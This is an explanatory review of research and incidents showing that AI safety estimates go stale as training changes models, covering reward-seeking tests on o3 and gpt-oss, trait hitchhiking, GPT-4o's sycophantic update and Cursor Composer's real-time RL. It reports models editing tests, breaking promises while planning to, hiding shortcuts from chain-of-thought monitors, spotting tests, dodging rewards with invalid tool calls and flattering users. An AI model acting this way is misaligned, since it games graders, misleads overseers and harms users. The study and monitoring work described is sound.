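A grader only approximates what the developer wants. If a model edits the tests so they always pass, it gets the same score as if it had repaired the code. Earning reward this way is called reward hacking. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency, in which the model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that even when the user or developer wants something else. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without becoming a reward-seeker.

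As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that does what its developer intends. But if a model is honest in a safety test only because it expects a grader to reward honesty, the measured failure probability holds only while the model expects this.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two kinds of model apart by making the grader's preference conflict with those of the other parties. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that describe the grader's preference as a fact. They didn't put the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test or not believe it. They call the result of the fine-tuning a belief, meaning information the model has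 absorbed that can change how it acts.

The researchers had trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. In early experiments, they gave these versions documents describing one party's preference at a time. This did not work, because each version changed its behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, the version trained to please the leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

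The final method therefore teaches two conflicting preferences at once:

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. Another copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks, and the researchers record how often each uses single quotation marks.
4. They subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

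If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a change from 98% to 99% is larger (0.70) than a change from 50% to 60% (0.41), because it halves the exceptions from 2% to 1%.

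The experiment used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Combining the three choices with six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair gives 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 144 for the four checkpoints.

The method mostly identified which party each of the three versions of gpt-oss-120b had learned to please. The exception was the user-pleasing version, which on average slightly favoured the grader over the user in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result. A constant bias could distort the gap at any one checkpoint but could not explain why the gap grows during training.

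### From the early checkpoint to the late one

The four o3 checkpoints come from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when two of those three conflicted with each other, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any document they read.

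The increase was clear for short Python problems and for a task that involved a promise, but smaller and uncertain for practical programming exercises and for coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the roles. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The early and late checkpoints broke the promise this often:

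| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance explains only a few points. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

Between the two checkpoints, the failure probability fell by more than half in models that expected a reward for honesty and more than doubled in models with the other belief. A developer who kept using the early figures would have overestimated the risk in the first case and underestimated it in the second. If the developer had tested only models that expected a reward for honesty, the later checkpoint would have looked safer.

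These rates describe the fine-tuned copies, not the original checkpoints. Fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because all the documents discuss honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in another test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

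In some transcripts, the choice was explicit in the late checkpoint's chain of thought. One chain of thought noted that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader only runs tests. The model then made the promise while planning to break it. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts because they were striking, so the selection does not show how common such reasoning is.

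Counting such statements might not have revealed the change. In other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints looked almost the same, reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acting to please them in 39% to 42%. The tests were different, so this does not contradict the main result, and earlier work had found that reasoning about graders increased over the run. But whether a safety estimate seems out of date can depend on which measure the developer repeats.

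### Does this happen in other models?

The evidence from o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. We can't use it to estimate how often the released o3 would break a promise, because OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies. That training may have reduced reward-seeking, but it may also have taught the model which situations graders check. In support of the second possibility, Højmark and colleagues point to some earlier evidence that safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

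Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents can also change unrelated behaviour. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and fine-tuned models across a wide range of other tasks, so they cannot rule this out.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their documents to work, had warned that a negative result on a new model could also mean the documents had failed.

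Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), not from reinforcement learning. The finding surprised them, and they caution against generalizing it to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 suggest the opposite. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and this difference grew over training. The model's unwritten reasoning about graders also increased. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward.

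Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the solution passed. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 2 points before and 15 after. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so both models had probably learned something more general than how to do that. But the gap grew by 53 points in one model and 13 in the other, so a developer could not have accurately predicted one model's result from the other's.

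Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, which Højmark and colleagues build on, showed that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. An estimate of the probability of sabotage, for example, could go out of date because a badly written coding test rewarded unintended behaviour.

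One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, where the training prompt permits the model to use the trick. The model still learns the trick, but it no longer learns to go against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, and cite later work in which common countermeasures hid the misbehaviour until something in the context triggered it. A test that lacked the trigger would underestimate the probability of failure.

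Companies have also found reward hacking in models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's coding model Composer.

### Why a behaviour can spread without being rewarded

Dishonesty can become more common even if no grader rewards dishonesty itself, as long as dishonest answers tend to score well for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

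Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let T be the average of s, which is the share of answers with the trait. Let w be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in T = Cov(w, s).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than the others. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share rises from 20% to 24%. The formula does not include the reward, and the result is the same whether the flattery caused the high scores or merely came with them.

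Small changes in an agent's behavior can compound quickly over many updates. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's data in 0.01% of runs, and every update multiplies the odds of deletion by 1.2. After about 25 updates it happens in 1% of runs, and after about 50 in almost half. A safety test of 3,000 runs at the start would probably have shown no deletions.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. In separate runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates with 16 new questions per update. After training, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. A guess among four options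 is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can double its reward by copying hints that are right half the time.

The formula closely matched the measured changes. However, it requires the answers' probabilities before and after an update, so it can explain a change but cannot predict one in advance. The weight w is the same one that importance sampling uses.

The formula also implies that selection cannot spread a trait that no answer shows, but a trait can be rare enough to look absent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that the rate of an unwanted behaviour planted earlier in training, measured on inputs like those used in training, rose from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

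Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards. One of its predictions is that training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computing power will favour strategies that work in many of them, such as reward-seeking.

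Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind has 10,000 chances to earn reward. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100 chances, but working out what the grader checks can still earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simple mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

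This prediction is uncomfortable because varied training is the usual way to correct models that learn the wrong lesson. If a model has learned that the right answer is always option B, a few questions with other answers will correct it. But a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly scores well on the new tasks too. If the prediction holds, a developer who adds many new kinds of task halfway through a run has good reason to repeat the test for reward-seeking, even if each new task looks harmless.

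### When training spoils the measurement

Repeating a test works only if it still measures the same thing. Many developers look for shortcuts and cheating by reading the model's chain of thought, usually with another AI model as a monitor. The monitor can find only what the model writes down, and training can change what it writes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied it to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

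A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If it only stops writing about them, it still gets whatever reward they bring, so by the logic of the Price equation, unmentioned shortcuts should spread.

The following invented figures, for 1,000 tasks at each checkpoint, show what this does to a risk estimate:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
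|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 100 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 90 | 40 |
| Rate according to the monitor | 9% | 4% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

The shortcut rate measured by the monitor falls by more than half, although the model takes as many shortcuts as before. Correcting for the shortcuts the monitor misses does not fix the estimate if the detection rate was measured on the old policy, because that rate is also out of date. For example, if an earlier study found that the monitor catches 90% of shortcuts, a developer might divide 4% by 0.9 and get 4.4%, which is still less than half the true rate.

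To correct the estimate properly, the developer has to measure the monitor's detection rate again at the new checkpoint. This requires a way of finding shortcuts that doesn't rely on the monitor, such as comparing a sample of finished tasks with a log of what the model did.

Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes one reason for a model to leave things out, but it may still do so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

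Tests for reward-seeking can fail in a similar way. When Højmark and colleagues stated the parties' preferences in the prompt, some models recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so the test would have counted a reward-seeking model as loyal to its users.

Teaching the preferences through documents avoids this problem for now, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether it will work on models that can recognise a planted belief. If such a model shows a smaller gap at a later checkpoint, it could be seeking reward less or it could have become better at spotting the test. A developer could check by training a copy of each new checkpoint to please the grader and seeing whether the method still detects reward-seeking in the copy. So far, Højmark and colleagues have trained only versions of gpt-oss-120b for this kind of check.

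## GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer: commercial models retrained on user feedback

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer changed while customers were using them, and the companies trained the new versions partly on those customers' reactions. GPT-4o was the default model in the chatbot ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave it five major updates in its first year. Composer writes and edits code for programmers, and Cursor can replace it with a new version every five hours.

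### Five days in April 2025

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH, and withdrew it within days:

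- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** The rollout was complete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of complaints that ChatGPT flattered everyone, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.
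- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** OpenAI explained the withdrawal in public.

A user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model, HH, also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

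Anyone who used ChatGPT throughout that week interacted with at least three policies: the old version, HH, and HH with a new system prompt. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a short-lived policy reached many of them.

### How harmless changes can combine

OpenAI trains its chat models with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

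Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and that three new signals each score it 0.4 points higher. With one new signal added, the frank answer still leads by 0.6 points, and with two it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training makes flattery more common instead of less. A developer who tested adding each new signal on its own would not have seen this reversal.

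Not all of the actual changes involved reward signals, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts are compatible, but they do not establish whether the thumbs signal would have caused the problem without the other changes.

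OpenAI tests the individual changes first, then tests the combined model before launch. A test for sycophancy at that second stage could have caught the problem, so the combination of changes doesn't explain why OpenAI missed it.

### Why HH passed

OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. It used evaluations of deception and hallucination more to track progress. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

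The A/B test had a different weakness. It partly measured how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model on feedback from those same buttons. If flattery earns more approval, a model that has learned to flatter will do better in the test. Testing more users would not have removed this bias, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

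Some of OpenAI's expert testers tried HH by hand, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", and reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its A/B results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, regards that decision as the biggest mistake in the episode.

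Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI's version is right, it mainly needed a better test. But if the company had identified the risk and chose to accept it, as the employees' account suggests, a better test would have helped only if a bad result could stop a launch.

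### The version OpenAI went back to

A rollback restores an old policy that may have the same fault. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to a version from late March called GG. Altman had written on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

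A method that compares a candidate with a baseline cannot show whether the baseline itself is acceptable. Suppose the baseline, GG, flattered users in 20% of the conversations where it should have disagreed, and the candidate, HH, did so in 40%. A comparison would correctly lead OpenAI to reject HH, but to judge whether 20% was acceptable, OpenAI would have needed a limit that did not depend on the previous version.

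Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Most of the cases probably involved versions other than HH, because HH was in general use for less than a week. A list of cases also can't show how many crises would have happened without ChatGPT. Still, these cases show that withdrawing HH did not settle whether ChatGPT was safe.

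### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI announced several changes to its launch reviews:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B results are good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
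- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest to check from outside. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted the lack of any official changelog. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a change to the personality instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026, and OpenAI announced a further update to the same model's style on 10 February. The later notes show that OpenAI now announces small changes, but not whether a poor sycophancy result has ever stopped a release.

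In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged their delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI also began to search conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, which it had not done in the spring. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

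The commercial pressure remained in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer with that goal has a reason to reward whatever brings people back, and HH won its A/B test partly by bringing people back.

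### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with AI models built in. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build that December, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of its users:

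1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, for example whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of regression tests, which check whether it has become worse at anything important.
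5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the loop starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five versions a day.

Cursor deploys each new checkpoint quickly and collects fresh data because its training method needs data from the policy it is updating. Reweighting older data becomes unreliable as the policy moves further from the one that produced it. CPO works similarly, but its new policies act in a simulator, while Composer acts on customers' code.

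Cursor had already tried this with Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that a cycle took only 1.5 to 2 hours.

For Composer 1.5, an A/B test gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
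| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements, published without sample sizes or confidence intervals. If one conversation in ten had contained a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the share to about 9.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 140,000 conversations with each version, which a company with Cursor's traffic can collect. None of the three measures is about safety, and an edit with a security hole counts as a success if it stays in the code.

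### Two exploits

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

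Discarding examples can also distort a risk estimate. Suppose Composer attempts 100 hard tasks and fails 80, breaking a tool call in 40 of those failures. The developer discards those 40, leaving 40 failures in the 60 logged tasks. The recorded failure rate falls from 80% to 67%, although Composer completed no more tasks than before.

The second exploit was less obvious because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so an edit that the user disliked could lower the reward. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because asking avoided that loss. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

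The same incentive had been useful in Tab. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion has a 20% chance of acceptance, showing it scores 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05 on average, so showing nothing is better. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Tab was meant to withhold uncertain edits, but a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug still needs the fix, even if it is risky.

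Cursor's regression tests might not have caught the second exploit early. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, lists a test for "eager editing", in which the model should answer a question without changing any code. A model that never edits anything would pass that test. The main benchmark, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's engineers and usually requires large edits, so it would show a collapse in editing, but a small decline could be hard to distinguish from chance.

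### What a short cycle can test

How many test runs would Cursor need to notice that an update had made Composer less safe? Suppose the old version fails in 1% of runs and the new one in 1.5%. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each version as roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two failure rates. The factor 7.85 reflects two choices. The test has 5% significance, so it reports a difference in only 5% of cases where there is none. It also has 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.015, n is about 7,700.

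The number grows quickly for rarer failures:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 785,000 |

At the 1% level, finding 7,700 different tasks and judging the results correctly is harder than getting enough computing power. Cursor's training system can start more than 500 isolated coding environments per second in each cluster, so it could start 7,700 in about 16 seconds. But if the failure is deleting a customer's database, even a rate of 0.01% is alarming, and testing at that level would be much harder because it would take 785,000 runs every five hours.

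Even an adequate test would often give false alarms at this pace. With a new version every five hours, Cursor would run about 34 tests a week. If none of the updates changed the failure rate, a 5% test would still give between one and two false alarms a week on average. A stricter test would give fewer but need more runs.

Gradual change is a bigger problem. Suppose every update raises the failure rate by a hundredth of its current value, for example from 1% to 1.01%. With an update every five hours, the rate would reach 1.5% after 41 updates, in less than nine days. Detecting a single step would take almost 16 million runs per version. Cursor could also compare each candidate with a version from a month earlier. The accumulated change would then be large enough to detect with a realistic number of runs.

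Live use provides far more data than any test set. At 400 million requests a day, Tab received 7,700 in less than two seconds. But customers experience the failures it counts. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, they experience about 39 additional failures in the 7,700 runs the developer needs to be reasonably sure of the change. If the developer deploys the next checkpoint as soon as the data from the current one are in, every live estimate describes the previous version.

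The relevant events may be even rarer for a chatbot. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from this estimate how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. But if an update doubled the rate, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users per version to detect the change, and OpenAI would have to be looking for those signs.

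### Do users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will complain, so each attempted exploit becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition a better model.

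Composer's later training gives some support to the first part of this argument. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of a missing library. The simulated tasks had no users who could object to these shortcuts, so Cursor found them with AI monitoring tools.

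GPT-4o's users also exposed the problem with HH within two days, after it had passed OpenAI's own tests. No planned evaluation did so as quickly.

But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's exploits arose because it did not. Cursor discovered the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate. The questions presumably annoyed users, but their annoyance did not correct the model until engineers changed the reward.

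Users also notice only some harms. If Composer writes a login page that stores passwords without encryption, the page works, so the programmer keeps the code and the loop records a success. Someone may steal the passwords a year later, but Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward cannot include the theft.

A hypothetical example shows how complaint rates can miss such a harm. Suppose 2% of edits contain a security hole, users notice one hole in 20 within the hour, and 10% of all edits draw a complaint for any reason. An update that doubles the number of holes adds only 0.1 percentage points to the complaint rate. If the same update makes users 3.13% less likely to complain about everything else, as in Cursor's A/B test, the total complaint rate still falls to about 9.8%, and the update looks like an improvement.

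In other cases the user notices the behaviour and likes it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were among the first signs of trouble, but they would have counted as positive feedback. Someone who wants help with malware is also more satisfied when the model complies, and the malware's victims can't rate the response.

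User feedback is therefore good for finding failures that annoy users immediately. The developer has to look separately for harms that users like, miss or pass on to others.

### When evaluations expire

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety testing relies on an easily overlooked step, in which developers freeze a model's weights before they evaluate and deploy it. Freezing the weights means that users get the same model that developers tested, and continual learning removes this step.

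The essay's hypothetical CodeBot could change in ways other than giving in to complaints about refusals. It might learn to attack software from conversations with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

Neither GPT-4o nor Composer quite fits the essay's case. GPT-4o did not learn during conversations, and OpenAI tested HH just before releasing it, so the evaluation was still current but did not cover the behaviour that mattered. Composer is closer, but Cursor still freezes each checkpoint, tests it and then serves it for a few hours. The essay described continual learning at scale for frontier models as still some way off, but a company can come close to it, as Cursor does, by making the ordinary cycle of training, testing and release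 very short.

The essay makes four proposals, which it says are not yet fully developed. One is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation. A drift bound could work well for Composer. A limit on changes in the editing rate would have triggered an alarm when Composer began asking far more clarifying questions, provided that Cursor measured the change from a fixed version and not from the one five hours earlier. Improvements, such as Tab's 21% drop in suggestions, would also trigger alarms, so someone would have to judge each one. A drift bound would have done little about GPT-4o, because it would only have required the evaluations that HH had already passed.

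The essay also recommends that developers log what a model learns from use, so that investigators can later trace a change in behaviour. For Composer, a log of every checkpoint's editing rate and training data could show the five-hour batch in which the decline began. A log makes such an investigation possible, but it does not replace experiments. OpenAI already knew which changes it had made to GPT-4o, but not which of them had caused the sycophancy. To find out, it would have had to train versions with different combinations of those changes. Three changes have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024.

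A third idea is to divide the model into a stable part that contains the safety behaviour and another part that learns. Composer has no such division, since every training step can adjust all its weights. Cursor could still keep some protection outside the model, such as a rule that blocks destructive commands, which model updates would not change. Sycophancy is much harder to handle this way, because OpenAI wanted to change GPT-4o's personality and so could not have frozen the part of the model that determines how it talks to people.

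Finally, the essay suggests continuous certification, in which regulators follow a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. It acknowledges that a model may learn to pass the tests, but tests can also leak into training by accident. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had presented CursorBench as free of this problem because its tasks came from private work. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that training for that model, a joint project with SpaceX's AI division, had included an old copy of Cursor's code. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left the score out. A regulator who relied on that benchmark every five hours would have received inflated scores each time.

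Real-time access also helps only if the developer measures the right things. A regulator with access to OpenAI's figures in April 2025 would have seen good test results and satisfied users. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and a rule requiring it to do so would probably have helped users more than faster access to the existing figures.

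## Fine-tuning and continual learning: later training that alters safety behaviour

When OpenAI and Cursor trained their models on user feedback, the behaviour that users had reacted to changed. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its data never mention. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned on maths problems may start answering dangerous requests it used to refuse. If the company still relies on a safety test from before the fine-tuning, its risk estimate is out of date.

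### Ordinary data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used public data sets that developers commonly train on to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

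Each model answered 330 harmful instructions before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data. The instructions came from 11 categories that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often it gave the worst rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
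| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates for each model differ because each data set has its own system prompt.)

In the last row, none of Llama's 330 answers was unsafe before the later training. If we treat these answers as independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the rate of unsafe answers. After training on harmless questions about images, the measured rate was 20 times that bound.

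With the same Alpaca data, larger steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the data did not always weaken it further. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 examples did no better, and both results were far above the original 5.5%.

### Why refusals are fragile

Each training step changes the model's weights to make the answers in the new data more likely. The same weights also produce behaviours that the new data do not contain, and nothing in the training step preserves them. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. Data sets of helpful answers may add to the problem, because the model does what the user asks in every example.

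However, fine-tuning may override a model's refusals rather than make it forget them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, traced the signals for refusing and complying through a model's layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal remained, but the signal for complying had grown stronger and determined the output. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% after fine-tuning, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that the models could still recognise a harmful request.

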